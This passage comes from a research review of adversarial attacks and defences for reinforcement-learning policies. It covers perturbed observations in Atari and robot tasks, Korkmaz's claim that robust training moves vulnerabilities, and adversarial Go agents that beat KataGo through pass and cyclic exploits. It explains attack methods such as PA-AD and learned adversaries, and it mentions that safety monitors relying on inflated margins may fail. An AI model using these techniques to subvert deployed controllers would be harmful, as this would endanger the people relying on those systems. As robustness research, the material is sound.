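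Most of the robustness comes from searching the ball. Weighting the worst transitions helps further, especially in RoadRunner, but training on only the single worst transition in each batch lowers the return in RoadRunner to about 25,000, with or without an attack. Li and colleagues could answer that the search is part of the maximum, because altered observations count as states in their theory. That is fair, but CAR-DQN shares this search with SA-DDQN and RADIAL, and the experiment doesn't establish that training must control the maximum error over all states.

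The claim that robustness needn't reduce return has better support. Throughout training, CAR-DQN's returns with and without an attack stay close in all four games. Its policies also outscore the standard network in RoadRunner when there is no attack. However, they started from that network and trained for millions more steps, which may explain part of the gain.

### Smoothness and dangerous routes

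More recently, researchers who build defences have accepted that steady actions aren't always enough. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) describe a traveller who has to cross a valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The narrow bridge is the better choice in clear weather, but the wide one may be better in heavy fog.

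The example also shows a limit to the argument that optimal and robust policies coincide. The traveller should step right near the left edge of the narrow bridge and left near the right edge. If the fog can shift their apparent position by more than the width of the bridge, a traveller who appears to be at one edge may be at the other, and the consistency assumption fails. Whether the two policies coincide depends on the size of the perturbation relative to the distances that matter in the task. By that measure, a one-step change of brightness in Pong is far smaller than a displacement of several feet on a narrow bridge.

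Nakanishi and colleagues take long-term danger into account without training a separate adversary. For a fixed policy, the adversary's value function is the agent's with the sign reversed, so the agent's Q-values are enough to work out what the adversary would do. They also penalize the adversary for departing from a chosen distribution, such as a uniform one over the ball, so it need not always pick the worst observation. These changes let the algorithm learn from stored experience and avoid the extra interaction with the environment that a trained adversary would need.

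They judged that earlier methods that rely on smoothness were not robust enough against stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues' results for simulated robots partly support this. Zhang's team tried five attacks on each policy, including two that they had designed to be stronger than the existing ones. In Humanoid the defence did very well. Under the worst of the attacks, a standard PPO policy's return fell from 5,271 to 884, while the best defended policy's fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the standard policy's return fell from 3,168 to 734. A defended policy trained with computed bounds scored 3,704 without an attack and 3,698 under an attack based on the value function that PPO learns, but the strongest attack cut its return by two thirds, to 1,224. This was still better than the standard policy, but a test using only the weaker attack would have missed the loss.

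## The view that training moves the weakness instead of removing it

In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) looked for fragile patterns in policies trained with SA-DDQN instead of measuring their returns under attack. Korkmaz concluded that the training removes sensitivity to some non-robust features but creates sensitivity to new ones. If that is right, researchers know how to test for the weakness that the defence removes but not for the one it creates.

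### The argument and its premises

The argument starts from Ilyas and colleagues' claim that image classifiers use non-robust features because these features help them classify images. The evidence for this is good, and includes the experiment with relabelled photographs. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) also filtered photographs until only fine detail remained, nearly invisible to a person, and networks trained on the result still classified more than half of the test images correctly. Korkmaz has no such evidence for policies, so the claim that policies use fragile patterns because these earn reward is an inference from classifiers.

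The next premise, that a defence penalises sensitivity only to the perturbations it models, is true by construction. The penalty designed by Zhang and colleagues covers changes of up to 1/255 per pixel and has no term for anything larger. Training can still affect how the policy responds to larger changes, because the same weights process every observation. An adjustment that steadies the policy within the modelled range could make it more or less steady outside that range.

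From these premises Korkmaz concludes that the policy becomes sensitive to something else. There are measurements that bear on this conclusion, but they need careful reading. Suppose that a perturbation of a given size lowers a policy's margin by 0.10 along direction A and by 0.03 along direction B. Training then cuts the effect of A to 0.01. If the effect of B is still 0.03, B is now the policy's weakest direction, although the policy hasn't become more sensitive to anything. Training has moved the weakness only if the effect of B has risen, say to 0.08. An attacker who searches for the weakest direction finds B in both cases, so finding a new weakest direction is not enough to establish Korkmaz's conclusion.

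### The spectra of minimal perturbations

Korkmaz's first test uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. A low-frequency pattern changes gradually across the screen, for example by making the left half slightly brighter than the right. A high-frequency pattern alternates from pixel to pixel.

Korkmaz took policies for RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, some trained with ordinary double deep Q-learning and some with SA-DDQN. For each, Korkmaz computed minimal perturbations with the Carlini-Wagner attack and kept only those below 1/255 per pixel. (Korkmaz reports finding some for the SA-DDQN policies too.) Write $\hat\eta(u,v)$ for the strength, in the perturbation $\eta$, of the pattern with horizontal frequency $u$ and vertical frequency $v$. The energy at frequency $f$ is then

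$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \sum_{\max(|u|,|v|)=f} |\hat\eta(u,v)|^2.$$

In all three games, the perturbations for SA-DDQN policies had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for standard policies. Korkmaz infers that the SA-DDQN policies "may be more sensitive towards low frequency perturbations".

The "may" is necessary because the comparison shows where the energy lies, not how large a perturbation each policy required, so it can't distinguish between the two cases in the example of A and B. Frames in which the attack found nothing also add nothing to the average, so the SA-DDQN spectrum describes only the frames in which the defence failed. Korkmaz doesn't report how many there were.

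### What low frequencies mean for image classifiers

Yin's team had already found the same shift in image classifiers, where adversarial training lowered the frequency of the perturbations that fool them. They also tested whether the weakness had moved to low frequencies. They added wave patterns of equal size, one at a time, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded each network's error rate. A network with standard training was highly sensitive to all but the lowest-frequency patterns. An adversarially trained network withstood the higher frequencies far better but did slightly worse than the standard one at the very lowest. When the team instead added random noise restricted to the lowest frequencies, the adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors as the standard one.

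So training did make classifiers more sensitive in a small part of the spectrum, but it made them less sensitive in most of it. Sensitivity therefore doesn't behave like a fixed quantity that training can only move around. Yin's wave patterns were also large, with a norm of 4 on each 32-by-32 colour channel. That is a typical change of 4/32 = 0.125 per pixel, or about 32 steps of brightness, whereas Atari defences train against a single step. Sensitivity may well increase only for changes much bigger than those in Korkmaz's spectra.

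Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same spectrum as fog, expecting it to cope better with foggy images. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Two changes with the same spectrum can affect a network quite differently, so it is risky to predict from a spectrum what will break a policy.

The shift doesn't occur in all classifiers either. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) attacked networks with perturbations confined to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best on standard networks and low-frequency attacks worked best on adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, standard networks were already most vulnerable at low frequencies, and adversarial training made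 them more robust across the whole spectrum. They conclude that the frequencies at which networks are vulnerable depend on the dataset. An Atari screen, with its flat background and small sharp-edged objects, resembles neither set of photographs, so we can't infer from the classifier results which pattern to expect there.

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) describes an experiment with a version of CIFAR-10 whose frequencies were flipped, so that slow variation became fine detail. During adversarial training on the ordinary images, the perturbations moved into the low frequencies. On the flipped images, they stayed in the high frequencies throughout. The dataset matters because the perturbations seem to go where its useful information is.

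This suggests a much more favourable reading of the shift. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, attribute the robustness of adversarially trained classifiers to their attention to dominant low-frequency information. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) likewise links the low-frequency perturbations of robust models to the information those models extract from low frequencies. In a game, even a policy that ignored everything except the large shapes on the screen would have some smallest perturbation that changed its action. That perturbation would have to alter the large shapes, so most of its energy would be at low frequencies. We would therefore expect spectra like Korkmaz's whether the defence had worked or had moved the weakness. Repeating Yin's test on Atari policies, with return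 in place of accuracy, could distinguish these two cases.

### One black pixel at a time

Korkmaz's second test looks for sensitive places on the screen. Let $Z_{i,j}(s)$ be the frame $s$ with the pixel at position $(i,j)$ set to zero, which makes it black. The first of two maps, KMAP, assigns to that pixel the value

$$\mathcal{K}(i,j) = Q(s,a^*(s)) - Q\big(s, \arg\max_a Q(Z_{i,j}(s),a)\big).$$

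The altered frame only determines which action the policy would now choose. Both Q-values come from the original frame. In the earlier Pong frame, the Q-values were 0.80 for "up", 0.78 for "stay" and 0.30 for "down". If blackening a pixel makes the policy stay, the pixel's score is 0.02. If the policy moves down instead, the score is 0.50. If the policy still moves up, the score is 0, even if the Q-value of "up" in the altered frame is only slightly higher than the next best.

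The second map, HMAP, compares action probabilities. Korkmaz turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax, $\pi(s,a) = e^{Q(s,a)/T} / \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/T}$, where $T$ is a constant, and computes the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{H}(i,j) = -\sum_a \pi(s,a) \log \pi(Z_{i,j}(s),a).$$

To compare whole maps, Korkmaz divides the sum of a map's entries by the square root of the sum of their squares, $S(\mathcal{K}) = \|\mathcal{K}\|_1 / \|\mathcal{K}\|_2$. If $n$ pixels have equal scores and the rest have zero, this ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, so squaring it gives a rough count of the pixels that matter. For KMAP, this count is in brackets in the table. A map with the same score everywhere on an 84-by-84 screen has a ratio of 84.

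| Game | KMAP, standard | KMAP, SA-DDQN | HMAP, standard | HMAP, SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 49.8 (2,480) | 1.95 (4) | 83.99999 | 83.9999 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 (1,475) | 4.9 (24) | 83.99999 | 83.99994 |
| Freeway | 53.7 (2,887) | 20.5 (419) | 83.9999 | 83.91587 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 (1,099) | 11.3 (128) | 83.999992 | 83.999993 |

By this measure HMAP barely distinguishes the policies, because cross-entropy isn't zero even when a pixel has no effect. With $T = 1$, every irrelevant pixel in the Pong frame scores about 1.075. A pixel that swapped the Q-values of "up" and "stay", and so changed the action, would score only about 0.00015 higher, too small a difference to stand out. Korkmaz acknowledges that the HMAP results are mixed and regards KMAP as the better guide.

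KMAP distinguishes between the policies, and the SA-DDQN map is sparser in every game, but a sparser map doesn't mean a more vulnerable policy. A pixel gets a score only if blackening it changes the action, so the simplest explanation for Pong is that far fewer pixels can change the SA-DDQN policy's action, which is what the defence was meant to achieve. The ratio doesn't prove that the policy is safer either, because it ignores the size of the scores, and Korkmaz doesn't compare their totals. For example, four pixels with scores of 0.02 each have a ratio of 2, and so do four pixels with scores of 5 each.

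Korkmaz also reports the entropy of each map after a softmax, which is low when a few pixels dominate. The entropy is lower for SA-DDQN in all four games with KMAP, but it depends heavily on the scale of the Q-values. A softmax flattens small scores and exaggerates large ones, so a policy can look more concentrated just because its Q-values are larger. For SA-DDQN in Pong, the entropy is 8.57, close to the maximum of 8.86, and corresponds to about 5,250 equally important pixels, while the sparsity ratio of the same map corresponds to four.

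KMAP also mostly tests changes outside the perturbation ball. Setting a pixel to zero when its brightness is 100 on the 8-bit scale moves it by 100 steps, whereas SA-DDQN trains against changes of one step. If the pixel is already black, nothing changes and its score is zero regardless of the policy. A KMAP score from a change outside the ball can't contradict a certificate for the ball. This isn't a fault in the test, since the relocation argument is about changes the defence didn't model, but setting a pixel to zero is a strange change to test, closer to a dead pixel in a camera than to an attack.

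The locations of the scores support Korkmaz's view better than the sparsity does. In RoadRunner, the standard policy is vulnerable along several rows, and the SA-DDQN policy along a column in a different part of the screen. In Freeway, the standard policy's sensitive pixels lie where the agent plays, while the SA-DDQN policy's form a regular grid. Korkmaz hypothesises from these patterns that adversarial training separates a policy's vulnerabilities from the features that matter for playing well. If these maps are representative, some pixels can change the defended policy's action but not the standard policy's, so adversarial training would have introduced new sensitivity.

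RoadRunner fits the hypothesis badly, however, because the *standard* policy's sensitive rows lie in an area the agent can't enter. BankHeist fits it worse, because its two maps show a similar pattern in small patches a few pixels apart, and Korkmaz concludes that some vulnerabilities remained the same after adversarial training. Korkmaz identifies the patch in the standard policy's map as the fuel gauge. The player loses a life when the fuel runs out, so a good policy ought to respond to the gauge. A high KMAP score can therefore reflect either a sensible dependence or a fragile one.

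Korkmaz compares standard policies with SA-DDQN policies but doesn't compare standard policies with one another, which would be a more basic control. Two standard policies that start from different random weights may also have sensitive pixels in different places, so the reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the defence.

Korkmaz's wording has become firmer over time. The abstract of *Non-Robust Feature Mapping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version of the mapping work, already describes the new features as "more intrinsic to the adversarial training". In 2024 Korkmaz wrote in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* that robust training "learns a new set of non-robust features" and that the resulting policies are neither robust nor safe. The support for the new features is a heat map restating the 2021 results, not a new mapping experiment. Korkmaz's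 longer 2024 paper does add a new mapping experiment, with a different method, and describes the unstable directions as disjoint from those of standard training.

### When the policy can't take its best action

KMAP has one more difficulty. Its scores use the network's Q-value for an action that isn't the best one in the original frame, and Korkmaz has separate evidence that SA-DDQN gets exactly those values wrong. Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, tested them by overriding the policy. In some share of the frames, the policy had to take the action with the second-largest Q-value instead of the largest. Korkmaz then measured the performance drop,

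$$P = \frac{\text{normal score} - \text{score with overridden actions}}{\text{normal score} - \text{lowest possible score}},$$

averaged over 10 episodes. SA-DDQN policies lost more than standard ones. In BankHeist the standard policy's drop never exceeded 0.55, even when Korkmaz overrode a large share of its actions.

A larger drop in performance alone doesn't prove that the Q-values are less accurate. If a policy often reaches situations with only one good action, taking the second-best action should reduce performance a lot, and accurate Q-values would reflect that. Better evidence would be that taking the action ranked worst reduces performance less than taking the one ranked second-best. *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) reports this reversal. The figures below are performance drops averaged over the share of frames in which the policy's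 action was overridden, from 0% to 100%.

| Game | Standard, second-best | Standard, worst | Robust training, second-best | Robust training, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.398 | 0.449 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.351 | 0.241 |

In all three games, the robustly trained policy loses less from taking its worst-rated action than from taking its second choice. The standard policy clearly loses more from its worst-rated action, as it should, in two games, while in Freeway the difference is within the margin of error. The 2026 study also tests RADIAL and the method of Li and colleagues, so the concern extends beyond SA-DDQN. It also finds that robustly trained policies assign higher Q-values to their best actions than standard policies do, although the two earn similar returns, which suggests overestimation. Korkmaz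 overstates the problem in saying that these policies assign "random values" to the actions they don't choose. Random values would make the two losses about equal, but the table shows a consistent reversal.

This matters whenever something prevents the policy from taking its first choice, such as a jammed robot joint or a safety filter that vetoes an action that would hit a person. The obvious fallback is the next action in the ranking. A robustly trained policy may perform perfectly until its first choice is blocked and then choose badly. A test that perturbs observations but leaves every action available wouldn't reveal this. A monitor that hands control to a human when the margin is small could also fail if training has inflated the margins.

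In 2021 Korkmaz only hypothesized that this happens because the training puts more emphasis on keeping the top action on top than on estimating values correctly. The 2026 study adds a proof for a small environment with linear Q-values. In a numerical version, the true values of three actions are 1, 0.09 and 0.10, so the third is second-best and the most likely to displace the first. Training can lower the penalty by scaling the weights for the first two actions up by 10% and those for the third down by 10%. The values become 1.1, 0.099 and 0.09. The best action is still on top, but the network now overestimates it and ranks the other two in the wrong order.

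The proof doesn't fully match SA-DDQN, though, because Korkmaz writes the penalty without Zhang and colleagues' cut-off. In the example, the first action leads by 0.9. With a small perturbation and a cut-off at 0.1, the penalty is already at its minimum before any rescaling, so it would not push the values out of order. The proof could still apply to frames with small margins, or with a larger cut-off. The measured reversal doesn't depend on the proof, but its cause remains uncertain.

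Duplicate actions may be part of the explanation. Kos and Song noticed that several action codes in Pong can have the same effect. A standard policy's second choice may simply be another code for its first, so forcing it changes nothing. SA-DDQN penalises flips even between equally good actions, so training could push the harmless duplicate down the ranking. Freeway, which has only three actions, all with different effects, is also the game where the two kinds of training differ least when the second choice is forced. The Q-values would still be wrong under this explanation, because two codes with the same effect should have the same value.

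Korkmaz also argues that accurate values and robustness conflict in principle, and gives an example with two states a distance of 1 apart. The true values of the two actions are 0.001 and 0 in the first state, and 0.8 and 1.0 in the second. A linear function that matches all four values switches its preferred action 0.005 of the way from the first state to the second, so a perturbation of size 0.01 can change the action chosen in the first state. Raising the first state's values to 0.8 and 0.7 moves the switch point to a third of the way and makes the policy robust, but overestimates the value of the better action in that state 800-fold.

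This result can hold alongside the proof by Li and colleagues that the optimal policy is also robust under their consistency assumption. If an observation 0.005 away from the first state still counts as the first state, the assumption holds there, and a robust policy with accurate values exists. A linear function can't represent it, because the function would have to stay level near the first state and rise later. A deep network can do that, so the example doesn't show that robustness conflicts with accurate values in the networks that play Atari games.

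## The view that a policy resists only the attacks it was trained on

In 2021, a year after they introduced SA-DDQN, Zhang and Chen published a stronger attack and tested it on their own defended policies. One of these was for Ant, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot earns reward by running forward. They had trained this policy with SA-PPO, the version of their defence for robots, and its return under the strongest attack from their earlier work was 3,412. The new attack reduced the return to 2,511, and another group's attack later that year reduced it to −1,296.

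The researchers who built these attacks still favour adversarial training. They think its protection is about as good as the adversary used in training, so the remedy for a failed defence is to train against a better adversary. Korkmaz argues that the defence creates new weaknesses, but on these researchers' view the weaknesses may have been there all along, and the earlier attacks weren't good enough to find them.

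### Attacks that plan ahead

Most of the attacks covered so far treat each frame separately, searching for the perturbation that most disturbs the current action. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call such attacks myopic and prove that four common types can miss the most harmful sequence of perturbations.

For example, suppose a policy can either stop at once for a reward of 0.5 or continue to a second state, where the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns nothing. Without an attack, the policy continues, acts correctly and earns 1. A myopic attacker alters the first observation so that the policy stops, which still earns 0.5. An attacker that plans ahead leaves the first observation alone and alters the second, so that the policy chooses the wrong action and earns nothing.

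To plan like this, the attacker needs to know where each action leads, which depends on the game as well as the policy's network. The attacker can learn this by trial and error, because finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang and Chen's team trained a second network as the adversary. It needs no gradients from the policy, so a defence that only makes gradients unreliable won't stop it.

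In Ant and HalfCheetah, two running tasks, the best earlier attack made an undefended robot stop, while the learned adversary made it run backwards, which earns a negative return.

Zhang and Chen also show that a policy can be fragile even without a neural network. An agent on a small grid looks up its best action for each cell in a table, and an adversary can shift the agent's apparent position by one cell. The agent reaches its goal when undisturbed, but the adversary can make it step into a trap repeatedly. Making the policy smoother would help little, because neighbouring cells near a trap call for different actions. Memory helps much more, because an agent that remembers its recent moves can often tell that a reported position is false. A planner that took this history into account found a policy with an almost perfect reward against the same adversary.

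### Training with a learned adversary

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) turns this attack into a defence by alternately training the agent against a fixed adversary and the adversary against a fixed agent. Whereas SA-PPO penalises changes in action, ATLA trains the agent directly for return under attack, so the agent can also learn to avoid states where a mistake would greatly reduce its return.

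Because of the grid example, the team gave some policies an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier observations. The table shows each policy's return under the most damaging of six kinds of attack. For each training method, the team trained and attacked 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
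| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and SA-PPO's type of penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Plain ATLA scores lower than SA-PPO in all four tasks. (According to the accompanying text, it does better in Hopper and Walker2d, but the figures support this only for the version with memory.) It does worst in Ant, where each observation has 111 numbers, compared with 11 or 17 in the other tasks. Combining the adversary, the memory and the penalty gives the highest return in every task, though only narrowly in Walker2d. A learned adversary therefore seems to be a useful addition to a smoothness penalty but a poor replacement for it.

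The penalty isn't enough on its own either. In Hopper, the team kept strengthening it but never matched ATLA's best return under attack, and at the strongest setting the policy scored only 1,436 even without an attack.

### A stronger attacker

An adversary that learns to perturb Atari frames directly has to choose tens of thousands of pixel changes at every step. In the games that Sun and colleagues tried, it learned to do little damage in the training time they allowed. In their own attack, PA-AD, a network called the director learns by trial and error which action would harm the policy most at each step. A second component, the actor, then uses the policy's gradients to search the allowed perturbations for one that makes the policy take that action. In Pong, the director only has to choose among six actions, and it can learn to save the harmful ones for when the ball is about to arrive.

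Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director, paired with an actor that always finds the best perturbation, is the strongest adversary the policy could face. In practice, the director and actor both fall short of this, and the attack needs access to the policy's network. Even so, with changes of 0.0002 per pixel, about a twentieth of one brightness step, PA-AD made an undefended Pong policy lose every point. The policy's return was −10 under the gradient-sign attack of the same size and 20, almost the maximum, under the older learned adversary.

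A learned attack can also look much weaker than it is if the evaluator picks the wrong settings. Sun and colleagues tried 216 settings of the older adversary on an undefended Walker2d policy. Only one reduced the policy's return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to its return of 4,472 without an attack. An evaluator who tried only a few settings would probably have called this policy robust.

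They then attacked the defended robots. In the next table, "ATLA" is the best version from the previous table, and "PA-ATLA" uses the same kind of alternating training with PA-AD as the adversary. Robust Sarsa, an older attack, steers the policy towards actions with a low estimated value.

| Training | Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | Robust Sarsa | 1,130 | 3,808 | 3,283 | 3,412 |
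| SA-PPO | Learned adversary | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| SA-PPO | PA-AD | 856 | 1,042 | 2,512 | −1,296 |
| ATLA | Robust Sarsa | 2,244 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 4,136 |
| ATLA | Learned adversary | 1,772 | 3,663 | 5,058 | 3,765 |
| ATLA | PA-AD | 1,232 | 1,224 | 2,576 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | Robust Sarsa | 3,002 | 3,966 | 5,226 | 4,124 |
| PA-ATLA | Learned adversary | 1,529 | 3,450 | 4,872 | 3,694 |
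| PA-ATLA | PA-AD | 2,521 | 2,248 | 3,840 | 2,986 |

ATLA's result in Ant is the best evidence for this view. The policy scored 3,765 against the kind of adversary used in its training and 220 against a kind that was not, although both could change the observations by the same amount.

Training against a stronger adversary may not be enough, as the Hopper results show. PA-ATLA, the policy trained against PA-AD, scored 2,521 against PA-AD but only 1,529 against the older learned adversary, so the supposedly stronger attack was the weaker one for this policy. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may adapt to the specific type of attacker it trains with. PA-ATLA's worst Hopper score in the table was 1,529, compared with 1,232 for ATLA, which is only a small improvement.

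Still, a policy can resist some attacks it was not trained on. Under PA-AD, undefended policies scored 160 in Hopper, 804 in Walker2d, −356 in HalfCheetah and −2,580 in Ant. Every defended policy scored higher, although SA-PPO's advantage in Walker2d was small.

The Atari results limit the view further. PA-AD couldn't reduce the SA-DDQN policy's return of 1,237 in BankHeist at all. In RoadRunner it cut the return from 46,440 to 38,652, somewhat more than a gradient attack with the same number of steps did. The action certification rate was over 98% in BankHeist and about 47% in RoadRunner, so the attack had far more frames to work with in RoadRunner. A proof holds against every attack within the ball, including those nobody has invented yet, and this is exactly what training against a particular adversary can't offer. (These policies saw single frames and had fewer actions to choose from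 than usual, which makes them easier to defend.)

RADIAL's DQN policy for RoadRunner lost little return under attacks of size 1/255. At 3/255, where its designers had reported fairly high returns, PA-AD cut its return from about 39,100 to 1,366, while the strongest of the other attacks cut it only to 9,808. A similarly trained A3C policy lost almost nothing at 3/255, so the training method alone doesn't explain the drop.

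### Opponents instead of perturbations

In a two-player game, an attacker can influence what a policy sees by playing against it, without directly altering its input. Gleave and colleagues studied this in 2020 with simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. They trained opponents solely to make a particular robot perform badly. The robots played below human level, so it was unclear whether better players would be as vulnerable.

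In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search that explores possible sequences of moves. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. With a few thousand visits, it plays much better than any human.

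Their adversary could only make legal moves, but during training it could query a frozen copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost almost every game to the full program and learned little, so the team started it against older versions of KataGo and raised the difficulty as it improved.

The first adversary they trained got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. The team then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing prematurely and trained again. This time the adversary learned the "cyclic" attack, in which KataGo lets its opponent capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. It won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and 72% against the original at ten million visits.

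These adversaries are so bad at Go that even amateurs beat them. They beat KataGo because it makes a particular mistake, and the first patch had removed one mistake but not the other.

### Three defences for KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of removing the cyclic weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had already tried the first. From December 2022, the developer started a small share of the program's self-play games, initially 0.08%, from hand-written positions with ring-shaped groups. The resulting networks never lost to the original cyclic adversary. For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's games played against the latest adversary. The third was a new program that used a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, in case the weakness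 came from the way convolutions combine local patterns.

They then trained new adversaries against each finished program.

| Defence | New attacker | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
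| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the series, trained for longer | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separate cyclic adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence went furthest. The separate adversary, which had never met the intermediate versions of the program, won at most 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But the last adversary of the series still won 42% of games at sixteen times as much search. The program had learned to beat each previous adversary in more than 95% of games (at 256 visits), so its designers could learn little from its record against old attackers about how it would do against the next one.

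Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, noting that the separate adversary needed less than 5% of the compute used to train its victim. The victim's total includes the training that taught KataGo to play Go, so the comparison overstates the compute spent on defence. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them once they were known. They propose finding attacks with less compute, so that a program can train against many more of them.

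In Go, unlike in the Atari studies, the opponent changes the real position on the board, no perturbation ball limits what it can do, and none of the programs had a certificate. The results therefore don't show whether SA-DDQN's protection holds at 1/255, but they do test whether training on known attacks prepares a policy for new ones. Go ought to be a favourable case, because the program is superhuman and already plays against an opponent in every training game.

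### One mistake or several?

All the new attackers in the table except the gift attack exploit ring-shaped groups. The rings differ in size, position and what lies inside them. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences are subtle to a human player and don't make the attack harder to answer, but a program that has learned to handle one kind of ring often mishandles another.

The vision transformer gives the clearest sign of a shared error. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo. That share is small, but an adversary that loses to amateurs shouldn't beat such a program at all unless the program misjudges the same positions as KataGo. The result also makes convolutions an unlikely cause of the error. Tseng and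 colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only itself may never have to learn how cyclic groups die.

When a reader asks in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, whether the attacks are fundamentally the same, KataGo's developer replies that the separate adversary and the one against the transformer both use cyclic attacks, and that which variant an adversary learns probably doesn't mean much. There are a huge number of possible situations with ring-shaped groups, self-play rarely produces them, and training doesn't push an adversary to find a second flaw once it has found one that wins. If so, each round of adversarial training repairs a few cases of a general error that was there from the start. That fits the view in this section better than the idea that training moves the weakness.

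The gift attack exploits a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones expecting to capture one back, even though a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer found that the network's raw predictions for such positions stayed the same when he changed the repetition rule, although the rule decides the outcome. Search has to look only two or three moves ahead to find the mistake, which would explain why more search fixes it more easily than the cyclic error. Running the attack on networks from before adversarial training began would test whether that training created the weakness.

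This evidence concerns the network's outputs and doesn't show what goes wrong inside it. Tseng and colleagues write that these programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, but a network could also lose these games by detecting the ring and then misjudging its chances of survival. Researchers could check by training a simple classifier to recognise rings from the network's internal activations. If the classifier succeeded on positions that the program misjudges, the error would probably lie in how the network uses the information, and showing the network more rings might not be the best remedy.

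### How strong should a training adversary be?

If robustness depends on the adversary, the obvious plan is to train against the strongest one available. One obstacle, Nakanishi and colleagues point out, is that alternating between training the policy and training the adversary takes about twice as much play and makes old experience hard to reuse, since the adversary learns from games against a policy that keeps changing. Their method, "virtual alternative training", avoids both problems because it needs no separately trained adversary.

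Its penalty on the adversary for departing from a chosen distribution also lets the designer set the adversary's strength. Let $p(\hat s \mid s)$ be that distribution and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. If the penalty is the KL divergence, and one ignores a further term for the randomness of the policy, the adversary's best choice is

$$\nu(\hat s \mid s) \propto p(\hat s \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{Q(s, \pi(\hat s))}{\beta}\right).$$

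Here $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$ is the value, in the true state, of the action that the policy takes when it observes $\hat s$. Suppose two permitted observations are equally likely under $p$ and lead to actions worth 1 and 0. With $\beta = 10$, the adversary shows the harmful one 52% of the time, barely more often than chance. With $\beta = 1$ it shows it 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ almost always.

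More basically, the strongest adversary can be too strong for a policy to learn from. If the policy loses every point whatever it does, training has no better actions to reinforce. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Schott and colleagues, illustrates this with a narrow bridge. Strong attacks near the bridge can teach the agent to take another route if there is one. But if the bridge is the only way across, an attack that blinds the agent halfway makes the task impossible, however long the agent trains.

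Their solution is to limit how much reward an attack may put out of reach. For each state and action, let $Q_0$ be the best return achievable without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable under the worst permitted attack, and $Q_\xi$ the best achievable under attack $\xi$. The attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving, for an $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, if

$$Q_\xi(s,a) \geq Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\left[Q_0(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\right].$$

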